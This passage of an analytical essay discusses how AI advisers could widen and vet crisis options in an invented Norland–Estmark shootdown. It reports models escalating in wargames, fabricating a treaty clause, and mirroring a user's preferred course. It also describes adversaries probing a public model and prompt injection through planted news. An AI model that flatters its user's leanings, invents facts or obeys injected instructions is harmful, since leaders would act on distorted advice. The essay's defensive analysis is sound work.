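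Models that write freely tend to suggest a wider range of options. In the 2024 Taiwan game, the National Security Institute noted that the AI council produced a long list each turn, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, and a campaign to win public support, while the human council focused on what it thought most urgent. This was a single game, and a leader with little time might prefer the shorter list.

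Free-form answers are harder to compare. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) put models in five simulated crises, including disputes over Taiwan, Ukraine and Cypriot waters, and scored how much pairs of their written answers differed. This inconsistency is a fault in a system that gives one recommendation, but staff who are collecting options can use it and sort the answers into groups afterwards.

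### Listing options before judging them

A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so its first option influences the rest. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, call this fixation, the term psychologists use when people get stuck on their first idea. In their example, a model that first proposes a fitness device that tracks progress goes on to propose more devices that track progress. Similarly, an adviser to Norland that first proposed a strike on the missile battery might go on to propose strikes on other targets. Arguing for the strike at length before proposing other options would probably make this worse, because more of the text influencing the next option would be about strikes.

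Deng and colleagues reduced fixation by having the model write short titles, revise them so that they differed, and only then expand them. In a crisis, the adviser would write one line per option, revise the lines until they covered different families of options, describe each option in full, and leave the assessment to a separate step.

Asking for several options in one answer also helps. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared this with separate runs on the same computing budget and found that it gave more variety at similar quality. The model also did better when it wrote answers one after another with the earlier ones in view. This seems to conflict with the evidence on fixation, but a model that can see its earlier answers can either imitate or avoid them, and an explicit instruction to differ probably makes it more likely to avoid them.

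A more elaborate version, tested in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), asks the model for five answers at a time and an estimate of how likely each one is. The prompt can also ask only for answers with probabilities below 0.10. Variety in poems, stories and jokes was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as when models gave one answer at a time, and larger models gained more. Quality fell when the prompt asked for too many answers at once.

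The probabilities themselves may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers, on questions with many correct answers. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 93 per cent of the possibilities and the version with probabilities covered 87 per cent. With a smaller model, the two were about equal. A designer can start with the plain request and add probabilities only if they help on crisis questions.

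If the adviser does list a probability with each option, staff should delete the probabilities before senior officials see the list. Each number estimates how likely the model is to write that option, and a president who saw "0.05" beside an offer of mediation could mistake it for the chance of success.

### Pooling many runs

Suppose that Norland's adviser proposes third-party mediation in 10 per cent of its runs. One run misses it with probability 0.9 and five runs all miss it with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so five runs show it at least once 41 per cent of the time. In general, if an option appears in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

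P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

and the number of runs needed for a given P is

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

The staff need 22 runs for a 90 per cent chance of seeing the mediation option. For an option that appears in 2 per cent of runs, they need 114. If three options each appeared independently in 10 per cent of runs, 22 runs would give them only about a 73 per cent chance of seeing all three.

Twenty-two runs with five options each give 110 drafts, most of them repeats. Software can group the drafts by family and flag near-copies, but it should not drop an option for being rare, since pooling is meant to find rare options. If mediation appears in none of the 22 runs, staff can be fairly confident that the model proposes it in fewer than one run in ten, but they can't tell from this whether mediation would be a good idea.

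### How alike the runs are

The number of runs needed depends on how much models repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured the similarity of the answers with embeddings. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. In their best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

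Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute the measurement in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). The software gives high similarity scores to answers to the same request even when they express different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers for comparison. But some of the effect remained, since pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

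Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated the request for a metaphor with 15 models and sorted the answers by content. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers, and many other comparisons appeared less often. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 when they counted every one, but only 1.9 among answers that gave a single metaphor. Much of the variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors to choose from, which is another reason to ask for a list.

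A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made a fairer comparison with people. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues collected 448,500 answers from 23 models in 13 languages and compared them with volunteers' answers to the same prompts. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between different models, and 0.657 between different people. Each prompt had only about three human answers. The models all had public weights, so the figures may differ for the strongest commercial systems.

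Similarity scores also depend on wording. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope score 0.71 because both descriptions mention sensors and an app, while two people's versions of the same advice about eating fruit score 0.37. The scores may therefore exaggerate the gap between models and people. This matters less for crisis options if coders group the options by how each one works.

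### Calmer models and narrower lists

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter tested two ways for staff to make an aggressive model calmer without technical skill. They reused the 2024 game by Rivera and colleagues, in which one model plays eight nations for fourteen days and picks from 27 actions. Each action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The researchers chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They ran ten simulations per setting.

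| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Add a reflection on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Add a reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

In the reflections, the model wrote up to 250 words of private thoughts before it chose its actions. In the version that worked best, it wrote about strategies for de-escalation. It then took no nuclear actions, compared with about six across the ten original simulations. Tension still rose over the fourteen days in every setting, but the average tension score on the last day was 6.5 with this prompt and 11.1 without it.

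The experiment used one weak model and a fixed menu of actions, and it didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so the calmer play may have made them less successful. Elbaum and Panter say that some escalation is desirable and that the aim should be to match a model's advice to its user's needs. The experiment also measured how forceful the chosen actions were, not how many kinds of action a model would offer.

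The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an adviser's options fall into five families with probabilities of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. If the choice of family is treated as a single draw, halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The largest rises to 77 per cent and the 10 per cent family falls to 3. The effective number of families drops from 3.8 to 2.2, and staff would need 74 runs instead of 22 for a 90 per cent chance of seeing an option from the family that started at 10 per cent. A real model draws word by word, so the figures would differ, but the direction would usually be the same.

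A low temperature made Mistral's moves less violent because its most likely moves were mild and its violent ones were rare. Cutting off unlikely answers removes rare de-escalatory offers along with rare strikes. If a model's most likely answer is violent, as GPT-5.2's was in the game where a nuclear launch carried no risk, a lower temperature would make its answers more consistently violent.

Training with human feedback seems to narrow models in the same way. Zhang and colleagues looked at 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct and found that the raters still preferred the more typical one. If a is the strength of that preference and b is how firmly the training holds a model to its original behaviour, then, among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

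(original probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + a/b.

When a equals b, γ is 2, which squares the probabilities just as halving the temperature does. This training may make models more repetitive, but it may also make them more restrained. In the games by Rivera and colleagues, the only model without it escalated the most, so a designer can't simply go back to the model as it was before this training.

Raising the temperature has limits too. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, found that the variety of metaphors rose with temperature and then levelled off. Only one setting exceeded that plateau, and about one word in seven was gibberish at that setting. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a way around this: the model generates a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, then writes it out at the usual setting. For Norland, the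 plan might be "ask a neutral state to visit the airmen", and the second step would turn it into a proposal with a named envoy and a deadline.

This suggests that the adviser should search for options and judge them in separate steps. It would search at a normal or raised temperature and judge at a low one, because consistency is useful in judging. Staff could run some searches with the reflection on de-escalation and others with a reflection on deterrence, then pool the results so that neither instruction shaped the whole list.

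### Several models

Judging by the similarity scores in Davey and colleagues' study, a second model adds more variety than a second run of the first. Jiang and colleagues are more pessimistic, having found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models, with some identical answers. They warn that models may share tendencies because their training overlaps. Both can be right, since a group of models may give more varied answers than one model but still much less varied answers than people.

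Using several models also protects against choosing the wrong one. Suppose one model proposes mediation in 2 per cent of its runs and another in 30 per cent. Staff who picked only the first would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing the option in 22 runs. With 11 runs from each, the chance is 98 per cent. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* supports this approach, because it finds that the model with the most varied answers changes with the question.

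Adding more models of the same kind might not fix a blind spot they all share. For example, none of the three models in Payne's 2026 tournament ever made a concession.

### Assigned viewpoints

Designers can also tell a model to answer from a particular point of view, such as that of a diplomat, a lawyer, a mediator or an adviser to the other side. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of personas matters. They built sets of personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, and picked the ones that differed most from one another. On a test that asks for new uses for everyday objects, their best set raised the variety of answers by 78.8 per cent over a plain prompt, and 98.5 per cent of the answers were still valid. Another language model judged the answers.

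Deng and colleagues think a persona works by directing the model to a different part of its training data, not by adding expertise. They therefore expected personas of famous innovators to work worse than those of ordinary people, because texts mention the famous ones together. If the same holds in diplomacy, "answer as Henry Kissinger" is a poorer prompt than "answer as a consular officer who visits prisoners". In their experiments, personas made sessions differ more from one another but worsened fixation within each session, since the persona stayed in the model's context throughout. Combining personas with titles written first gave the most varied ideas, more varied than people's.

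Dong and Yakura found the opposite when they built personas from their participants' real backgrounds. The best model reached only 75.3 per cent of the human writers' variety. The two studies used different tasks (metaphors versus fitness products), and Dong and Yakura measured variety with embeddings, while Deng and colleagues classified ideas by meaning. Dong and Yakura also didn't ask the model to revise its ideas to make them different, which may explain much of the gap.

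In Norland's crisis, a lawyer might ask for consular access to the airmen and a joint inquiry into the flight path. A mediator might propose that a neutral government hold the radar records. The rival's adviser is probably the most useful, since that adviser would ask what Estmark's leaders need before they can release the men, such as a public acknowledgement that they had a right to investigate. No one has published a test of these viewpoints on crisis options. In the nuclear benchmark, models gave North Korea far more nuclear advice than they gave the United States, which suggests that a model playing a foreign adviser may fall back on stereotypes.

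### Retrieving past crises

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, so the model can use material that its training barely covered. Elbaum and Panter recommend it as a next step for crisis advice. The obvious collection is International Crisis Behavior, which has written summaries of its crises, separate data on each state involved, and a set of "near crises", disputes that did not quite become crises. The near crises are especially useful because some of them ended before force became likely.

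Researchers have already broken many of these summaries into single actions. *What is Escalation?* (2024) combined the work of expert coders and a language model on 475 crises, and kept only details that two experts, or one expert and the model, had reported. This gave 15,487 records of what states thought, said and did to one another. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) matched a model's eight possible actions with the project's categories to compare models with states in real territorial disputes. An adviser built on such records could search for every case in which a state got detained airmen back and list what that state had tried.

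Ordinary retrieval would serve Norland badly, because it returns the passages most similar to the question. The top ten results might all be about reconnaissance aircraft, and several might describe the same shooting. A common correction picks documents one at a time and gives each candidate d the score

λ × (relevance of d) − (1 − λ) × (similarity of d to the closest document already chosen),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and a lower value favours variety. *DIVERGE* (2026) used this technique and others to build comparison systems, because it found no existing retrieval method designed for varied answers to open questions. Simply combining retrieval with prompts that ask for variety worked poorly. It would be more reliable to search once per family, for example for crises in which a third party carried messages about prisoners.

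Past cases can also mislead. A War on the Rocks article defending historical analogies argues that policymakers would be worse off without them, but accepts that they can distort. Mediation that freed prisoners once may not do so again, and the summaries leave out concessions that are still secret. The adviser should therefore use past cases for ideas and record what differed, such as how long the release took. None of the crisis studies described here measured whether retrieving past cases widens a list of options.

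### What suggestions do to the staff

Most of this work studies options the model generates alone, but Norland's planners also think of their own, and the adviser's list may change what they think of. Dong and Yakura asked people to write metaphors with no AI, with ideas supplied by AI, or with AI polishing an idea they had already written. As a group, those who received ideas produced the least varied metaphors. Those who wrote first produced metaphors almost as varied as those written without AI, although their polished explanations were more alike. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) similarly found that people's ideas became less varied when the model made suggestions or took the lead, but not when it asked them questions.

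Individual users have little reason to notice when AI makes a group's ideas less varied. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports a large experiment with stories and scientific hypotheses in which AI help improved each person's work and saved effort, but the pool of work became less varied as more people used the same system. More varied AI agents and closer interaction with them reduced this loss. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that AI's product ideas were better on average than people's but more alike, and *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier experiments on essays, stories and brainstorming.

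These experiments measured variety across hundreds of people who were not planners, whereas a government in a crisis needs one good list. The closest parallel to the experiments is several ministries that consult the same adviser and then meet to compare ideas. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation even though it came from one source. Planners can guard against this by spending ten minutes writing their own options before they open the adviser's list. The adviser could then ask about the types of options they had missed before it proposed any.

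### Adversarial option generation

Even a long list of options may leave the president with one favourite and a dozen that look weaker. Adversarial option generation has no settled definition, but here it means having a system search for an option that would meet the president's goals as well as the favourite while using less force. Unlike dialectical inquiry, which builds a counter-plan on opposite assumptions, it accepts those goals as they stand.

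Suppose Norland's president favours destroying the battery that fired the missile. The search has five steps.

1. The staff write down the interests at stake, in this case the four from Norland's objective.
2. They rate how well the strike would protect each one, from 0 to 10, and give a reason. This often shows that the favourite is weak on something the president cares about. A strike does little to free the airmen.
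3. The system proposes an option that uses less force, and someone who doesn't know which option the president prefers rates it on the same scale.
4. If the new option falls short on any interest, the system receives the shortfall and the reason, and tries to repair it.
5. The search stops when an option passes or when the system has used up a fixed number of attempts.

An option o passes against the favourite f if it rates at least as high on every interest i (v_i(o) ≥ v_i(f)) and uses less force (F(o) < F(f)). The table shows an invented example of a search.

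| Option | Airmen | Right to fly | Allies | Avoiding nuclear war | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite: destroy the battery | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | |
| Telephone Estmark and offer to compare radar tracks | 5 | 4 | 4 | 9 | No |
| Add a joint statement with allies that lawful flights will continue | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | No |
| Add an escorted flight with an allied aircraft outside Estmark's airspace | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | Yes |

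A president might dismiss the telephone call alone because it looks weak on two interests. Each repair to the option addresses a specific shortfall. Kennedy's small group made a similar repair in 1962, when it kept the American side of the missile trade secret because the trade threatened the allies' confidence.

The president should also see the version with the joint statement. It falls one point short on one interest but carries less nuclear risk than the option that passed, so a strict rule would hide a choice that many leaders would prefer. The ratings are the weakest part of the method because small changes in them can reverse the result, and a system that rated its own proposals could pass almost anything. If an honest search finds no alternative to the strike, the president should hear that too, because it strengthens the case for the strike.

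The search looks only for options less forceful than the president's favourite. If the favourite were the telephone call, the search would find almost nothing, even if the call were a mistake. Whenever the favourite is mild, staff should also search for a more forceful option that protects the interests better.

No published experiment appears to have tested this procedure, with or without a leader. The closest use of the term is in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026), where "adversarial" means testing a plan against the enemy's best reply. In 50 invented military scenarios, the friendly side won 92 per cent of simulated battles when the enemy made a single random reply and 82 per cent when it chose the best of eight. In the same study, critics attacked several plans and the two strongest were revised. The final choice was a revised plan in 76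 per cent of scenarios, but revision barely reduced the pressure from the enemy's replies. The plans came from simple random sampling, without a language model, and the scores were the benchmark's own.

Experiments offer indirect support. Models produced more varied ideas when told to make them differ, and milder moves when told to think about de-escalation. But in neither case did they have to do the hard part, which is to propose an option that serves a leader's own goals as well as a rival option does.

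## Checking each option before it reaches the leader

Searching family by family and pooling many runs might leave Norland's staff with 24 distinct options. The president must act within six hours and will read about five of them. Staff could rate every option and keep the top five, but this could lose the variety that the search found. If three strikes, a display of fighters and a freeze on foreign accounts rated highest, the five would cover three of the eight families, with an effective number of 2.6, making them barely more varied than the list the staff wrote without help.

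### Cutting the list without losing its range

Governments already have rules for shortening lists of options, though they wrote them for projects like roads and computer systems. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's guide to judging spending proposals, tells officials to start with a broad longlist, drop any option that fails the objectives or a few critical conditions, and carry about five forward. They must explain why they dropped the others. The current course always stays on the shortlist as a basis for comparison, even if it fails the objectives. *Phase*, guidance from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, adds that teams should fix their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to invent a criterion later to remove an unwelcome option.

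For Norland, the current course means flying as before, keeping forces at their present alert level and letting Estmark charge the airmen. The Treasury warns that officials who exaggerate the dangers of carrying on make intervention look better than it is. Staff under pressure to "do something" could easily make that mistake.

The Treasury's usual shortlist offers too little variety for a crisis. Besides the current course, it contains a preferred plan, a more ambitious version, a less ambitious version and the minimum that would meet the objectives. If the preferred plan were a strike, the president would see four sizes of strike, much as Kennedy saw several versions of one landing in 1961. The Treasury lets officials add options of other kinds. Crisis staff should always do so and keep the strongest surviving option of each kind.

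If more families have options that pass the checks than the page can hold, staff can combine options that fit together, such as a telephone call and a pause in flights, and give each remaining family one line. If no option in a family passes, they should leave that family empty and give the reason, because a weak filler option makes the whole family look weak.

The Treasury also advises against adding up weighted scores, since the weights have no objective basis. In a crisis, an impossible option could still get a high total, so it is safer to put each option through separate checks.

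### Five checks on three options

Suppose the adviser's 24 options for Norland include these three: ask Sundria, a neutral state, to visit the airmen under the inspection clause of a 1994 border treaty; suspend reconnaissance flights for 72 hours; or destroy the battery that fired the missile. The factual checks come first, so that nobody spends time forecasting Estmark's reaction to an option that depends on a nonexistent mediator.

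| Check | Ask Sundria to visit the airmen | Suspend flights for 72 hours | Destroy the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Sundria has an embassy in Estmark, but the treaty has no inspection clause | Yes, the president controls the flights | Yes, if government lawyers find a legal basis |
| Can Norland do it in time? | The request, yes; the visit, probably not | Yes, within an hour | Yes, aircraft need four hours |
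| Can Norland undo it? | Yes | The suspension, yes; the public announcement, no | No |
| How would Estmark read it? | As a way to delay the charges without giving in, or as interference | As reassurance, or as an admission of guilt | As punishment, or as the start of a war |
| What does it cost if Estmark does not respond? | Little, though the airmen face charges | Three days of intelligence and some prestige | The airmen remain prisoners, and pressure grows to strike again |

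The first check matters because language models can write as fluently about invented treaties and envoys as about real ones. In the National Security Institute's Arctic game, the AI playing Russia declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around a drilling platform and cited the 1974 convention on safety at sea. The Latvian defence attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. The AI also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. A gamemaster had reviewed the AI's moves for obvious errors, but both mistakes still reached the players.

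Norland's staff should therefore have a lawyer read the treaty itself and have someone telephone Sundria's embassy. The false clause is no reason to drop the whole option, because Sundria can still ask to visit the airmen as a courtesy.

Breaking Defense notes that the subtle errors in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment take more expertise to correct. Such errors can also share a cause. According to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Staff who find one invented clause should therefore search the other options for the same kind of error. Henley reports that the organisers of DASH-3 observed no invented material. But those tools planned military operations, whereas a diplomatic option often depends on what a foreign official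 will agree to, which no database holds.

For the second check, staff have to count every step between the president's order and its effect. Sundria's foreign minister must agree, its ambassador must reach Estmark's foreign ministry, and an official there must take the message. If each step independently has an 80 per cent chance of happening in time, the chance that all three do is 51 per cent (0.8³). The president could still order the request now, because a message that arrives before the charges may delay them even if the visit takes place next week.

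Reversibility is harder to judge, since Norland can undo an act without undoing its effects. Flights can resume after 72 hours, but Estmark might then describe ordinary flights as a new provocation. An easily reversible step also reassures less, because Estmark's leaders know that Norland could withdraw it tomorrow. Staff should explain this trade-off to the president rather than treat reversibility as a pass-or-fail test.

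The last check applies to force as much as to diplomacy. Planners tend to ask what happens if the rival ignores an offer but forget to ask the same about a strike. If Estmark absorbed the attack and kept the airmen, Norland would have used its most dramatic option without getting what it wanted.

Staff may drop an option that fails the first or second check, because those depend mostly on verifiable facts. The other three involve judgements about risk and the rival that are the leader's to make, so staff should attach the results of those checks to the option as short notes.

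### Using a model to play the rival

The fourth check needs someone to think like Estmark's leaders, and software can now attempt this. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) describes a CIA tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The most detailed public test of an AI playing a rival is the National Security Institute's game of November 2025, in which fifteen defence attachés and other senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0 in the role of Russia.

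The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, under naval escort. In each of five turns, NATO's players agreed on moves by majority, and the AI answered with one combined Russian decision. Its instructions were to weigh strategic priorities, the influence of Russian institutions and the risk of escalation. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that presented Norway as the aggressor. The response split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument.

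The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia said the AI's ambiguity and deniability resembled real Russian conduct, but they found it too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or applied pressure through a private call between heads of state, as Russian leaders have often done. Specialists said that the Kremlin tends to see hostility even in well-meant Western actions, and that avoiding humiliation often matters more to it than material losses. An AI rival without those traits would probably make an offer look more likely to succeed than it is.

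The game had another weakness that matters even more for checking options. Participants thought the AI kept up its pressure whatever NATO did. A simulated rival that responds the same way to a concession and a threat cannot help staff choose between them. The prompt included a penalty for escalation, which partly explains the AI's restraint. No Russian official took part, so the specialists could judge whether the AI's behaviour was plausible but not whether it was accurate.

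Models may do better at predicting general human tendencies. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the survey profiles of participants in Kertzer and colleagues' hawkish-bias experiments and had it answer as those people, both alone and in groups. In five of six group comparisons, the experimental change moved simulated and human groups in the same direction. One of the three tasks concerned reactive devaluation.

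A model might therefore warn Norland that Estmark will distrust an offer simply because it comes from Norland. But the researchers recommend using such simulations to choose which experiments to run on people, not to replace those experiments, and averages over survey respondents are weak evidence about a particular president. Cohen (2026) goes further in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, arguing that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how odd real people are.

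### Stereotypes and mirrors

A model playing a rival may rely on its view of the country rather than the facts of the crisis. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured this by having four models score two proposals, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, while the prompts changed only which power supported them. GPT-5's average score was 80.5 out of 100 with American support and 63.2 with Russian support. Gemini's averages were 85.0 and 36.2. DeepSeek's scores barely differed by supporter until the prompt also asked for a reason, and then its average for Russian support fell by 33 points.

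Some of this caution may be justified, since a sponsor's record affects whether a plan will work. But the models applied it without being asked and didn't show how much weight they gave it. The study was small, with ten runs for each combination of proposal and supporter. Still, a model that marks down anything Estmark endorses could reject the one option Estmark has already indicated it would accept.

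The direction of the bias is hard to predict. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested older models and found that they often recommended less escalatory actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The models in the later nuclear benchmark showed the opposite bias when they advised North Korea. An AI rival could therefore escalate too little or too much, depending on the model and the country.

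The model may also mirror its user. If a staff officer's prompt shows that the president wants to strike, the model may portray Estmark as responding only to force. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, argues that sophisticated AI could reinforce decision-makers' existing leanings and make them overconfident, for instance about how vulnerable an enemy's nuclear forces are to a first strike. Calabria is making an argument about future systems and doesn't measure the effect. But the goal in the prompt may well drive the rival's behaviour, as it seemed to do for Red in League and Dawson's game.

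Staff can check for both faults before relying on an answer. They can run the rival once with real country names and once with neutral labels, and compare its answers with and without a request for reasons. They can give it several possible goals, such as fear of attack, a wish to look strong at home, or a plan to push Norland out of the area, and see which options still work under all of them. Two officers can ask it the same question with opposite hints about what the president prefers. If the rival's answer follows the hint, staff learn nothing about Estmark from it.

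Payne asked his models for a confidence level and an estimate of the risk of misjudgement with every forecast. This is a sensible format, but the forecasts still went badly wrong late in games with deadlines. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, would go further and keep any wargame that uses language models out of crisis response until it has an auditable safety case, meaning documented evidence that it is safe for that use. One reason is that the model's language can determine what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world as a result. For now, staff should use an AI rival only to raise questions for people who know the country, and never as grounds for dropping an option.

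### When restraint invites attack

Some critics would argue that an adviser that keeps offering leaders ways to step back may produce the war it is meant to prevent, because an aggressive opponent sees restraint as weakness. Deterrence works by convincing an attacker that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) quotes the historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, who write that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens" and depends on how the other side understands threats. A concession could weaken deterrence without anyone noticing until the next attack.

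The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the disagreement in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his deterrence model, wars begin when an aggressor doubts the defender's strength or resolve, so concessions are dangerous and firmness is safe. In his spiral model, both sides mainly want security. Each arms or makes threats to protect itself, the other takes this as preparation for attack, and firmness leads to the war both feared. The two models recommend opposite policies, and which one to follow depends on what the opponent wants.

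The Munich agreement is the standard example used to argue for deterrence. In September 1938, Britain and France let Germany annex the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March and attacked Poland in September 1939. Days before the attack, Adolf Hitler told his generals that their enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. Historians still argue over whether Britain or Germany made better use of the extra year, but the concession did not satisfy Hitler and seems to have lowered his opinion of his opponents.

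The 1962 shootdown of an American U-2 over Cuba is closer to Norland's crisis. Kennedy's advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack from the air any missile site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy held back the attack. He did not know that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission. A strike would have punished Khrushchev for something he had not ordered. Khrushchev accepted a settlement the next morning. Restraint was not the only reason he settled, though. The blockade was in place, and Robert Kennedy had warned the Soviet ambassador of military action.

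A rough calculation shows when a restrained step is worth the risk. Let p be the probability that Estmark acts mainly out of fear. If it does, restraint turns out better than firmness by an amount G. If Estmark is testing Norland, restraint turns out worse by an amount L. Restraint is the better choice on average when

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L).

If experts put G at 6 and L at 2 for the 72-hour suspension, the president should choose it if the chance that Estmark is afraid exceeds 25 per cent. For a permanent end to the flights, with G at 8 and L at 24, the chance would have to exceed 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but they show why a short, limited step can make sense even when a leader doubts that the opponent is afraid. Jervis similarly advised preferring policies that do well if the assumption about the opponent is right and do tolerable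 harm if it is wrong.

### Does showing an option amount to recommending it?

Defenders of a wide-ranging adviser reply that it only shows the leader an option. They say the president can still reject the suspension and order the strike, with a clearer idea of the alternatives. This reply is partly right, because the calculation above cannot be done for an option that nobody has written down.

That reply is incomplete, however. Listing an option implies that the staff think a sensible leader might choose it. If the list leaks after a war, the president will have to explain rejecting a peaceful option, and that prospect puts pressure on the choice beforehand. A leader who badly wants to avoid a fight may also take the first respectable way out. The reply would fail completely if the adviser gave de-escalatory options more space, warmer wording or easier checks than the others.

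Munich is a useful test of the reply. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, already favoured a concession, so he didn't need an AI adviser to suggest one. He lacked a firm option that looked workable, because his military chiefs had advised that nothing could stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia. An adviser that looked for a serious option in every family of options would have searched as hard for ways to resist as for ways to settle, though Chamberlain might not have listened.

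So the reply holds only if the adviser searches in both directions and puts every option through the same checks, and if each note on the rival's reading states the belief the option depends on. For the suspension, the note could read, "Works if Estmark fears attack. If Estmark is testing us, expect new demands within days." Staff could add signs that would distinguish the two cases, such as Estmark asking about Norland's bombers or starting to reinforce the border.

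### A rival that knows the adviser

The calculation assumes a single crisis and a rival that does not know Norland's habits. If Norland's adviser reliably steers presidents towards concessions, Estmark gains from each incident and has a reason to cause another. Estmark might not need spies to learn this. If the adviser runs on a public model, Estmark's staff can describe the crisis to that model a thousand times, see which offers come up most often, and hold out for the most generous.

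Norland can make this harder by using several models, adding options that its own planners write, and keeping the objective and internal documents secret. Offers that expire, or that depend on Estmark moving too, also give away less to an opponent who is only waiting. Norland can catch many bad concessions by asking whether it would be content to give the same answer after the next shooting.

An adviser that reads news reports could also pick up a planted false story, for example that a rogue officer fired the missile or that a friendly government has offered to mediate. Five websites that repeat the story can look like five confirmations. Documents may also contain hidden instructions for the model, which security researchers call prompt injection. The adviser should list the sources each option depends on, and staff should count original sources, not copies. Staff can also rerun the search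 without material from outside the government. If an option disappears, someone should verify the outside material before the option goes forward.

### Staff who filter the list

People inside the government can distort the list with less effort. Rusk filed Bowles's memorandum against the Bay of Pigs invasion instead of passing it to Kennedy, but Bowles knew it existed. When software drafts 24 options and an officer deletes 19, the deleted ones may have no human author to defend them. An officer can also run the adviser repeatedly until the list looks right, or apply the checks unevenly, for example by rejecting mediation because Sundria "may not reply in time" while passing the strike even though it depends on clear weather. Matlin lists "decision laundering" among the failures of AI wargames, and it is a good name for presenting a choice already made as the result of an analysis.

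The main safeguard is a record of the filtering that the person doing it cannot edit. For each dropped option, the record should state who dropped it, why, and what fact would bring it back. It should also contain the prompt and output of every run, including discarded ones. An official outside the planning office should keep the record. The president's page should carry one line of totals, such as "Use of force: 10 considered, 1 shown. Mediation: 2 considered, none shown, both too slow," so that the president can quickly ask about mediation.

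After its Arctic game, the National Security Institute recommended a similar record for AI rivals, covering the alternatives the model considered and why it rejected them. The AI in the game had mostly described what its moves would achieve, not why it chose them. But a model's own explanations are weak evidence, since asking for reasons changed the scores in Chupilkin's experiment. The most dependable entries are people's notes on their own decisions and the raw output of each run.

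A drawback of keeping a complete record is that people will not write down an option that a leak would ruin. Kennedy's private assurance about the missiles in Turkey depended on very few people knowing of it, and a log circulated to the whole staff might have prevented it. Norland could let one trusted official hold the text of such options and enter only "one private option, sealed" in the main record. But that official could then hide an option from the president, so a second person with no stake in the plans should be able to open the file.

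## Building dissent into the procedure

Suppose the checks leave Norland's president with a page of five options from five families, and seven ministers have forty minutes to discuss it. The defence minister speaks first and argues for destroying the battery, and two colleagues agree. The foreign minister has doubts but keeps quiet. The ministers spend the remaining time on which aircraft to send, and nobody argues for any of the other four options.

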